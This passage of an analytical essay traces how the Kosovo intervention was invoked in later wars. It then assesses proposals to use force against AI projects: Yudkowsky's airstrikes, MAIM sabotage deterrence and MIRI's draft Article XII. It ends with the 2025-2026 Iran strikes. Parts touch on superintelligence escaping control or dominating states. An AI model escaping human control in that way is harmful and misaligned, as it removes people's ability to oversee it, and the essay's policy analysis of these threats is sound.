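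The facts did not support the claim. Russian officials said about 2,000 civilians had died in South Ossetia, but Russia's own investigators later counted 162. An EU fact-finding mission under the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini reported in 2009 that Georgia's attack had been unlawful and that part of Russia's initial response had been lawful self-defense. It also found that much of the Russian campaign went far beyond defense and that Georgia had not committed genocide. It added that Russia could hardly rely on a right of humanitarian intervention that it had consistently rejected over Kosovo.

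Few governments were persuaded. By 2022 about 100 states had recognized Kosovo, while Ingimundarson counts four besides Russia that recognized the two Georgian regions: Venezuela, Syria, Nicaragua and Nauru. Even Russia's closest neighbors did not recognize the regions, although they did not officially condemn Russia.

### Libya, 2011

The Libyan war was different because the Security Council had authorized the use of force. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. The resolution permitted "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and set up a no-fly zone, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. The intervening states therefore didn't need the Kosovo precedent to justify their actions, and Ingimundarson finds that Kosovo never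 became a key reference point.

Within weeks, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO kept bombing until rebels captured and killed him in October. The states that had abstained in March had not agreed to a change of government. The coalition could argue that civilians would never be safe while Gaddafi ruled, but the same argument could apply to many other rulers.

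In 2014 President Vladimir Putin complained that the West had bombed Libya "instead of imposing the so-called no-fly zone". This misdescribes the Security Council's resolution on Libya, which allowed more than a no-fly zone. His 2022 complaint that the West had perverted the Council's decisions on Libya is harder to dismiss. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that did not authorize force, and the Russian ambassador told the Council it could not consider Syria separately from events in Libya. Russia had other reasons to protect the Syrian government, so Libya may have served partly as an excuse.

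The Libya intervention shows that authorization at the start does not control what a coalition does later. Resolution 1973 had no end date, and three coalition members could veto any attempt to withdraw it. Brazil responded in November 2011 by proposing that the Council monitor how states used such mandates. The Council never adopted the proposal, which Brazil called "responsibility while protecting".

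### Syria, 2013 to 2018

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Russia was shielding the Syrian government in the Council, and American officials reportedly studied Kosovo as a model for acting without the Council's approval. On 29 August the British government published its legal position that, if the Council was blocked, Britain could still take exceptional measures to relieve an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Britain's ambassador had used almost the same words about Kosovo in 1999.

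The government set three conditions for using force. First, there had to be convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme and large-scale humanitarian distress that required urgent relief. Second, it had to be objectively clear that there was no practicable alternative to force if lives were to be saved. Third, the force had to be necessary and proportionate to relieving that distress, and strictly limited in time and scope to that aim.

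NATO had failed to supply such a list in 1999. The list's condition on evidence is stricter than anything in the Commission's principles, because the attacker must convince other countries as well as itself. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify who decides whether the evidence has been generally accepted. It also requires no vote or partners, so a single state could act alone and judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

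Parliament voted 285 to 272 against military action on the day the government published the test. President Obama then asked Congress for approval, and before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

The United States launched missile strikes in April 2017 after another chemical attack, but offered no worked-out argument under international law. Most legal commentators condemned the strikes, but Franchini and Tzanakopoulos note that governments other than Russia's were ambiguous about their legal basis. A year later the United States, Britain and France struck three sites after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, and Britain relied on its three conditions again. Russia proposed a resolution condemning the strikes. It failed by three votes to eight, with four abstentions, a weaker result for the attackers than NATO had in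 1999.

The strikes of 2018 lasted one night and hit targets connected with chemical weapons, so they easily met the condition that force be limited. Whether they met the other conditions is more doubtful. International inspectors had not yet examined the site in Douma when the strikes took place, and did not conclude until 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out the attack. Chemical weapons also caused only a small part of the killing in Syria, so one night of strikes might deter their use but could do little to relieve the distress that was supposed to justify the strikes.

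### Crimea and Ukraine, 2014 and 2022

After Ukraine's pro-Russian president fled Kyiv in February 2014, Russian troops took control of Crimea. The region held a referendum on 16 March with the troops present, and Russia annexed it two days later. Putin's speech that day, *Address by President of the Russian Federation*, is the best-known use of the Kosovo precedent, which he said "our western colleagues created with their own hands in a very similar situation".

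Putin was talking about Kosovo's secession, and he quoted the International Court of Justice's 2010 advisory opinion that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not break international law. He did not claim a right of humanitarian intervention, because he denied that Russia had intervened. He said local "self-defence units" had taken control, though a month later he admitted that Russian soldiers had backed them. He cited the 1999 bombing separately, as evidence that the West ignored the Security Council when it liked and had no standing to lecture Russia.

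Crimea does not fit the Kosovo precedent. In the same opinion, the Court distinguished Kosovo's declaration of independence from declarations connected with an unlawful use of force, which are illegal. Kosovo declared independence nine years after the war, having spent most of that time under UN administration, and its constitution forbids it to join another state. Crimea's "independence" lasted about a day. Putin mocked the argument that deaths had made Kosovo special, saying that by this logic Russia would have to make sure that every conflict had casualties. But the Commission's first threshold principle requires mass atrocities, and Crimea had seen none.

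The United States replied that Kosovo was unique, the journalist Bojana Barlovac reported that week. Other governments did not need that argument to reject the annexation. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members backed a resolution declaring the referendum invalid, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained. The General Assembly then voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to call on states not to recognize any change in Crimea's status. About 15 states have recognized the annexation, some only in supportive statements.

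In February 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's borders, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, appeared with Putin in Moscow and said that his generation found war in Europe hard to imagine. Putin answered that everyone had witnessed one when NATO bombed Belgrade without the UN Security Council's approval. The state news agency TASS quoted him as saying it was "a very sad example, but it is a hard fact".

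Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in a speech on 24 February 2022. Russia's UN ambassador, Nebenzia (2022), sent the speech to the Security Council as notice of self-defense in *Lettre datée du 24 février 2022, adressée au Secrétaire général*. In the speech, Putin listed the bombing of Belgrade first among the West's illegal wars, before Iraq, Libya and Syria. He complained that when Russia brought up the bombing, Western officials preferred to talk about the circumstances rather than international law. His complaint is a hostile but recognizable description of the "illegal but legitimate" argument.

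Putin did not adopt that argument himself. He claimed to be acting lawfully, "in line with Article 51", as translated in Interfax's *Putin announces special military operation over situation in Donbas*. Allison (2023), in *Russia's Case for War against Ukraine*, reconstructs the steps. On 21 February Russia recognized two separatist territories in eastern Ukraine, Donetsk and Luhansk, as states. It signed mutual assistance treaties with them, they asked for help, and Russia said it was joining in their defense. The claim fails at every step, since the territories depended on Russia, whose arms and troops had sustained them since 2014, and Ukraine had not launched an armed attack. Chatham House's *Ukraine* (2022) adds that neither Ukraine nor NATO had threatened Russia with force.

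Putin said that the purpose of the war was humanitarian, to protect people who had suffered eight years of "genocide" by the Ukrainian government. Ingimundarson puts the civilian dead in the region at over 2,000 since 2014, nearly all of them in the first two years. The toll was serious, but Russia had helped to start the war that caused it, and the Ukrainian government was not trying to destroy a people. Albanian Daily News' *Putin Meets Guterres, Kosovo on Focus* reports that in April 2022 Putin told the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, that Donetsk and Luhansk had the same right as Kosovo. Medvedev joked the next month that the West should not forget the Kosovo precedent.

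On 2 March 2022 the General Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine as aggression, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. Two weeks later the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its operations and said it had seen no evidence to support Russia's allegation of genocide. Russia ignored the order. In 2024 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over most of Ukraine's case, so it has not decided whether the war was legal, as it did not in the case of Kosovo.

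### Whether Kosovo caused any of these wars

As predicted, other states have invoked Kosovo as a precedent, most clearly Russia. There is much less evidence that Kosovo led any state to start a war. The legal argument for invading Iraq was older than the Kosovo war. Russia fought in Georgia and Ukraine to keep both countries out of NATO and under its influence, and it formally claimed self-defense both times. Governments had also used humanitarian pretexts long before Kosovo. In 1938 Hitler justified his demands on Czechoslovakia by claiming that its German minority was being persecuted.

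The strongest case that the Kosovo precedent changed a government's behavior is Russia's recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Russia had refused for years to recognize them, but did so six months after the West recognized Kosovo. However, Russia's war with Georgia came before the recognition, and Ingimundarson attributes the reversal to Georgia's attack and Russia's wider aims in the region. The West's example may have affected how Russia ended the war, but it probably didn't affect Russia's decision to fight.

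Kosovo may also have influenced Russia less directly. The Loop's *Why the 'Kosovo precedent' was a gateway for Russia's abuse* argues that the precedent opened the way for Russia's abuse of international law. Putin has brought up the bombing of Belgrade for years, and Allison asks how much of Russia's case is calculation and how much is belief. If Putin sincerely concluded in 1999 that the rules did not bind the powerful, the war helped shape the thinking that he brought to the invasion of Ukraine. Nobody can test this, and he had many other grievances.

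It is also hard to tell whether the language Russia borrowed from the Kosovo case made other states more tolerant of its actions. Almost no states recognized its conquests, but 58 abstained over Crimea and 35 over the invasion. Allison thinks that Russia aimed its arguments partly at non-Western governments looking for a reason not to take sides. The charge of Western hypocrisy may have been reason enough for some of them, though others depended on Russian arms, grain or goodwill. The most likely harm from Kosovo is therefore that NATO governments found it harder to rally other states against Russia.

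The objection of abuse is weaker than the one Cassese and Lowe raised, but it still counts. It also applies to self-defense, which aggressors have abused far more often than humanitarian claims and which nobody proposes to abolish. Unlike humanitarian claims, though, self-defense has a trigger that outsiders can usually check. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos call legitimacy a "weasel word" because people can agree on the term while disagreeing about what it requires and who decides.

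### Goodman's reply

Ryan Goodman, then at Harvard Law School, responded to the objection in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (2006). He considered the fear of pretexts a main obstacle to a legal right of humanitarian intervention, but argued that such a right could in important respects discourage wars with ulterior motives.

He begins from the fact that aggressive governments already give public reasons for their wars. If the law allowed humanitarian intervention, some that now claim self-defense would claim to be rescuing people instead. Leaders who tell their public that a war is meant to save people create expectations about how they will fight it and when they will stop, and critics can hold them to that aim. The target can also weaken the case for war by ending the abuse or letting in monitors. A leader who has announced a mortal threat or a claim to sacred territory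 has much less room to accept a concession.

Goodman could not observe how states behave under a legal right that did not exist, so he relied on political science research into how disputes escalate. That research suggests that the issue governments say they are fighting over affects the risk of war, and that leaders can become trapped by their own rhetoric.

The Syrian crisis of 2013 fits his account well. Obama had tied the threatened strikes to chemical weapons, so when Syria offered to surrender them, the stated reason for attacking largely disappeared. Obama's reluctance and the likelihood of defeat in Congress also weighed against attacking. The 2018 strikes stayed within the narrow aim that Britain had published.

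Russia's conduct counts against Goodman. In the speech announcing the invasion, Putin said Russia had no plans to occupy Ukrainian territory, and seven months later he annexed four more Ukrainian regions. Goodman's mechanism needs an audience that can learn the facts and punish a leader for straying from the stated aim. Russians who tried this in 2022 faced prison. Democracies do not always provide such an audience either. The invasion of Iraq went ahead even though inspectors were at work there and had found no banned stockpiles. A defender of Goodman can answer that the wars in Iraq and Ukraine were justified mainly as self-defense, so they do not test the effect of a humanitarian justification.

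Libya and Kosovo suggest that a humanitarian aim can widen a war as well as limit it. Once leaders have described a ruler as a danger to his own people, leaving him in power looks like failure. In 1999, NATO had promised to protect the Kosovo Albanians, and when its first strikes did not protect them, it intensified its bombing.

Goodman's evidence also may not carry over to a new law. Disputes that governments have described in humanitarian terms may have stayed small because little else was at stake. If describing a dispute that way brought legal benefits, governments with large ambitions would do it too, and the pattern might disappear. His reply supports the Kosovo verdict less than the reform he wanted, because an attacker whose war is merely "illegal but legitimate" has claimed no right whose terms a court or the Council could enforce. But it refutes the assumption that a humanitarian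 excuse can only make aggression easier.

### Safeguards that the cases support

Evidence from someone other than the attacker would have made the most difference. In Iraq, Georgia and Ukraine, independent investigators or judges found that the attacker's central factual claim was false or badly exaggerated. In Georgia and Ukraine, they did so only after the attack. In Iraq, inspectors were already in the country and asking for more time, so a rule requiring states to let such work finish would have counted heavily against the invasion. But such a rule could delay help when people are dying, as they were in Kosovo, and a state can exploit it by keeping inspectors out.

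Votes by states outside the coalition are also a useful check. The General Assembly's votes on Crimea and Ukraine separated those cases from Kosovo more clearly than any argument about uniqueness. Winning such a vote before attacking would carry weight because the coalition would have risked losing it. Slaughter also came to value the process because several governments deciding together are more likely to ask what happens after the fighting ends.

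The cases of Libya and Syria support putting the aims in writing, with a condition the target can meet and an end date for the permission. Under Resolution 1973, the coalition's members could block an end to the mandate. If it had expired after 90 days, they would have needed nine votes and no veto to extend it.

Russia's annexation of Crimea is a reason to ban a coalition from keeping territory or changing its status. Putin's assurance in 2022 shows that a promise not to do so gives little protection, so a coalition would do better to hand control to others quickly, as NATO did when it accepted a UN administration in Kosovo.

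Calling a war unique, by contrast, has not prevented abuse of the precedent. Western governments said it about the bombing and again about Kosovo's independence, and Russia made the same claim in return. None of these safeguards would have stopped Russia in 2022 or the United States in 2003, because neither needed anyone's agreement to attack. The safeguards give other governments grounds to refuse when an attacker wants their help, bases or votes.

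## 2023 to 2026: Proposals to use force against dangerous AI projects

The best-known proposal to use force against AI projects came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 29 March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In an article that TIME published the same day, he argued that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI with anything like current methods, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die.

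Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. They would track every GPU sold and lower the limit on computing power for training as methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

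Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied two days later that he meant the risk that the target would retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He imagined that Britain, the United States and China believed large training runs might kill everyone, while Russia was building a cluster and threatening nuclear retaliation for any attack on it. He argued that the allies should announce well in advance that they would strike anyway, so that Russia did not count on them backing down. He thought this held even if the allies were wrong about the danger. This is a reasonable argument about how to avoid a war by miscalculation, but it does not show that the strike would be justified.

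Yudkowsky gave a brief legal argument in reply to critics who accused him of advocating violence. He said that lawful force differs from unlawful force, and that treaties, like laws, ultimately rest on force. This works for a country that has signed the treaty, but the strike he described would hit one that had not. He conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and called his proposal extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, and thought that without the attack Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But the Security Council had unanimously condemned that attack as a violation of the Charter. Although he did not mention Kosovo, his position therefore comes close to the "illegal but legitimate" verdict on that intervention, in that a coalition would break the normal rules because so much was at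 stake.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made a different argument that also led to the use of force. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument starts from the fear that a rival with superintelligence could dominate every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. A great power that sees a rival racing to build it will sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. If every great power expects this, none of them will race. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument doesn't require a treaty or a shared belief that AI will kill everyone.

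The sabotage could range from covert tampering and open cyberattacks to physical attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues present physical attacks as a last resort. Besides data centers, the targets could include the energy infrastructure that supports AI training, as Delaney writes in a review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. NATO's attacks on Serbian power supplies in 1999 show how quickly strikes on such targets affect civilians.

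MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds that this theory and Yudkowsky's article both assume that outsiders can see when AI progress reaches a dangerous level and can interrupt it in a way that delays superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly describe what frightened states have an incentive to do, and such a prediction needs no legal basis. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper does not make clear whether it predicts such attacks or recommends them. A defender of the theory conceded in a comment under their article that the paper could have been clearer. He said that large AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage and that states should keep them that way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also predict that capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent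 threat to their survival.

A forecast can be accurate even if the conduct it predicts is illegal. Deterrence works through threats, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threatening to bomb a data center as clearly as it prohibits bombing one. Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force, so covert sabotage is harder to classify.

Motive also matters to a claim of legitimacy. A state that sabotages a rival because it fears an uncontrolled AI can say that it is protecting everyone, whereas one that does so to avoid falling behind is protecting its own position. The same defender of MAIM lists both fears as reasons to attack. Other governments would struggle to tell which fear motivated an attack, especially if the attacker had a large AI project of its own.

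Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails at several points. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which step should provoke an attack. One of the paper's authors replied that states could draw the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, since rivals could detect it and it would probably take months to produce a decisive lead. That line is clearer than most, but some companies were already saying in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial part of their code. A government watching that share rise would have trouble telling when research had become fully automated.

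Rivals might also miss a project run underground or across many sites. If they did attack, the target could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere. The attack could also start the war it was meant to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and American leaders might then treat any Chinese threat as a bluff. *Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if states secured their projects against cyberattack and covert sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would be left.

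Wildeford and Delaney also object that most people currently see AI training as a normal activity and missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale". Many governments would have to see certain training runs as close to an act of war before anyone could call a strike legitimate. NATO did not face this problem in 1999, because massacring villagers was already widely condemned.

### What Article XII would permit

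MIRI's governance researchers tried to supply the missing rules in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al. 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training new AI systems with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring.

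Article XII covers the use of force for enforcement. Many treaties leave this possibility unstated, but Scher and colleagues thought spelling it out would strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder.

Any single party may take necessary and proportionate Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is developing or deploying artificial superintelligence (ASI) in breach of the agreement's main bans, or "imminently intends" to. That party judges the evidence itself and can act without a vote. The agreement's computing limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already released, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow. Exceeding the limit would not justify action by itself, because the activity must also aim at ASI, but the attacking state would decide whether it did.

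The draft requires a consensus of the Executive Council to send inspectors to a suspected site at short notice, so either the United States or China could block the inspection. It requires no approval for bombing the same site. Scher and colleagues hope that states will wait for the agreement's dispute procedure, under which an accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires.

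Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", other measures come first, such as trade or financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, though a state need not try all of them. The exception could easily become the normal case, since Scher and colleagues justify pre-emptive action by the speed of the threat.

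The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, disabling particular facilities and military attacks on AI hardware. Parties must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This wording is weak for a treaty that allows bombing, though the laws of war would still forbid attacks that could be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

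The draft's ban on pretexts is much firmer. It prohibits annexation and permanent occupation, and no party may use Protective Actions to take territory or resources, change a government or pursue wider military aims. Russia's seizure of Crimea and NATO's war in Libya are good reasons to want these limits. The ban on changing a government would be the hardest to keep. If a government rebuilt its data centers after each attack, the coalition could come to believe that removing that government was the only lasting solution, much as the powers that intervened in Libya came to believe about removing Gaddafi.

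When a state acts, or as soon afterwards as security permits, it must publish a Protective Action Statement. The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set out the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once the target meets them. The target would then know what it had to do, and other governments could hold the attacker to its commitments. NATO did something similar in April 1999, a few weeks into the bombing, when it listed its demands on Belgrade and its conditions for suspending the strikes.

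The draft requires the action to end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when inspectors verify that the target has surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips, or when the attacking state decides that the threat is over. It sets no end date, so an attacker that disputed the evidence of compliance could continue for a long time.

The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action after it has begun. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can order extra monitoring, require the attacker to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker. No institution could do as much to NATO. But the draft leaves this review to the two states most likely to carry out an attack, at least until others join the Council. If the Council's findings need a consensus, as amendments and inspections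 do, either state could block a finding against itself.

The other parties promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with sanctions or reprisals. They also agree that an action meeting the article's requirements is not aggression. If most states signed this agreement, much of what Franck called the jury of governments would have promised in advance to accept compliance with the article as a defense. They could still find that a particular attack did not comply, but a government that depended on the United States or China would have an easy reason to stay silent.

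Article XII applies to states that never join and to states that leave. A party may withdraw with twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its machinery for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build ASI, the remaining parties may attack it. Scher and colleagues write that no state, inside or outside the agreement, can be allowed to create ASI. They cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced UN sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea.

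### Self-defense in place of the Security Council

The draft's legal argument is in Article XII, which declares that the development of ASI anywhere would threaten every party, that states have a right to self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and that the scale and speed of the threat may require them to act pre-emptively. States do have a right to self-defense, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a company training a model is not attacking anyone.

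Even lawyers who would allow a state to strike first require that an attack be imminent. The draft instead applies "imminently" to the forbidden activity, which must be under way or about to begin. The catastrophe may be years off, or may never come if the developers turn out to be lucky or right. In Evans's terms, such a strike would be preventive. The rule would also be permissive if applied to other dangers, because a state could attack any foreign research it believed might one day threaten its survival. It would have given states a case for attacking every early nuclear program.

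The article also leaves out some of Article 51's requirements. The draft requires a public statement but no report to the Security Council, and it does not list a Council decision among the events that end a Protective Action.

A treaty cannot remedy this on its own. Treaties do not bind states that have not accepted them, so a non-party cannot breach the limits on training. Article 103 of the Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over their other agreements, so the parties also cannot make an unlawful attack lawful by agreeing that it is not aggression. The case for force under the draft is stronger against its own members, who would have consented to Protective Actions when they joined. African Union members gave similar consent to intervention, but they left the decision to their common assembly, whereas Article XII of the draft lets one member decide to attack another. A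 government under attack would also surely say that it had withdrawn its consent.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues list are also weak support for a self-defense argument. The first, Chapter VII of the Charter, relies on the Security Council, while Article XII is designed to work without it. The others are Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, which the United States and Britain defended by pointing to earlier Council resolutions. These cases show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programs, which is useful evidence for deterrence, but not that the law permits it.

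The draft formally avoids the Kosovo route, since states relying on it would not admit to breaking the law or need a Security Council vote to fail first. But if other governments rejected the claim of self-defense, as many probably would, the attackers would have to fall back on the same considerations as NATO's defenders in 1999: the gravity of the danger, the failure of other measures, their limited aims and the number of states behind them.

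The draft could damage the ban on force more than an admitted exception would, because it claims a right instead of pleading what Vidmar calls an excuse. If dozens of governments endorsed Article XII, they would accept a reading of self-defense that covers unintended and possibly far-off dangers. Other states could then apply that reading to biological research or anything else they feared.

The draft gives the Security Council an oddly small role, given that this coalition would be much better placed there than NATO was. If the United States and China both supported action, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. They would have a good chance of getting lawful authorization against a state that no permanent member protects. Requiring them to ask, with a deadline of a few days, would be a small burden in most cases. The Kosovo problem would then remain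 only where it is unavoidable, when the project belongs to Russia or another permanent member, or to a state that one of them is determined to protect.

### Whether states would need to use force

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes and doubt that an agreement would need such strong enforcement. People justify racing to build ASI by assuming that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions were true, a race would be self-defeating. Rivals might attack before the project was finished. The developer might lose control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If the developer kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country.

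Katzke and Futerman argue that leaders who understand these dangers face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than one in nine. Even imperfect monitoring could give it that much confidence. They conclude that once leaders understood the dangers, the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

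The result depends on the payoffs. A leader confident of controlling an ASI might value winning the race far more than mutual restraint, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman show how easily this could happen with an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. A government that cares above all about its own survival would go ahead, despite the risk to humanity. Scher and colleagues want military action available for such cases, in which a government wrongly believes that a recklessly built ASI would benefit it.

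Fear of war also deters a government only if it expects its rivals to fight. Katzke and Futerman therefore still depend on force, though they leave it out of the treaty and hope nobody will have to use it. One advantage over Article XII is that states would not be endorsing a new legal right to attack. The disadvantage is that, if deterrence failed, states would not have agreed in advance on what evidence an attack required or when it had to stop.

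Another way to avoid an attack is to reduce the fear behind it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper notes that writers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Public promises would help somewhat, but an aggressive government could make them and then break them once it had overwhelming power. A sincere government might also be replaced, or change its mind once domination became possible. The paper therefore also looks at ways to make domination difficult or impossible in practice, some of which depend on technology that does not yet exist.

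They are more hopeful under realistic conditions, because rivals would be unsure whether AI could bring such dominance and might need only a little reassurance to decide against war. But such restraint addresses only the fear of what the United States would do with an AI it controls. It would not reassure a government that fears the AI will escape control, which is the fear behind Yudkowsky's proposal and MIRI's draft.

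### What governments have said and what they may owe

The official measures that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reviews go much less far than these proposals. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans uses of AI that pose an "unacceptable risk". The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Neither the Act nor the treaty addresses the risk of human extinction or provides for force against a project abroad. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the United States, by contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level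 AI. Scher and colleagues published their draft a year later and acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist.

Bryan Druzin and his two co-authors argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate the danger from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. States adopted it mainly for environmental problems, but Druzin and his co-authors consider it a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies. The threat need not be immediate. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas that were ten to fifteen years away.

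The duty can also extend to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant harm that activities on its territory cause to people in other countries. If all these steps hold, a government that lets a laboratory endanger the rest of the world may be breaking the law before anyone is hurt. The weakest step is the precautionary principle, because its status as general international law is unsettled. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to find that a precautionary approach shifts the burden of proof to the state behind a risky activity. An accused government could therefore argue that others must prove the danger.

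Under MIRI's draft, other states have no legal complaint against a state that has not signed it. A breach of this duty would give them one. They could demand that the government regulate the laboratory. If it refused, states injured by the breach could take countermeasures, such as suspending trade commitments they owe it, but the law on countermeasures does not allow force. The duty would therefore strengthen the legal basis for the sanctions that Article XII lists as earlier steps, but it would not make the airstrike lawful.

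## 2025 to 2026: The strikes on Iran and the return of "illegal but legitimate"

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and MIRI's draft treaty cites those strikes among its precedents. The strikes and the much larger war that followed in 2026 are the closest recent case of states using force against a technology they feared. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. But by June 2025 it had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent and could have brought it to weapons grade within days, according to press reports collected in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog.

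Most international lawyers who commented on the June strikes thought them illegal, but the claim of self-defense was stronger than it was eight months later. The attackers seemed to argue that they had their last chance to stop an Iranian bomb. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, was open to treating Israel's campaign as lawful anticipatory self-defense. Two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, write in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) that they saw no imminent attack in June 2025. But they accepted Israel's campaign as part of a war that Iran had been fighting through allied armed groups since the Hamas attack of October 2023.

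The fighting stopped on 24 June. President Trump said the American bombs had "obliterated" the nuclear threat. By most accounts they set the program back, but Iran then expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, could no longer say for certain where the enriched uranium was.

### The attack of 28 February 2026

Mass protests broke out in Iran at the end of December 2025, and the government violently suppressed them in January. D'Alessandra (2026) writes in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that human rights monitors have reported more than 7,000 dead and perhaps as many as 30,000. Trump told the protesters that help was on its way, but none came, and his administration went back to pressing Iran over its nuclear program.

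On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at American bases and at countries that had taken no part in the attack, including Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The war closed major air and sea routes, and by the end of March it had killed nearly 2,000 people across the region.

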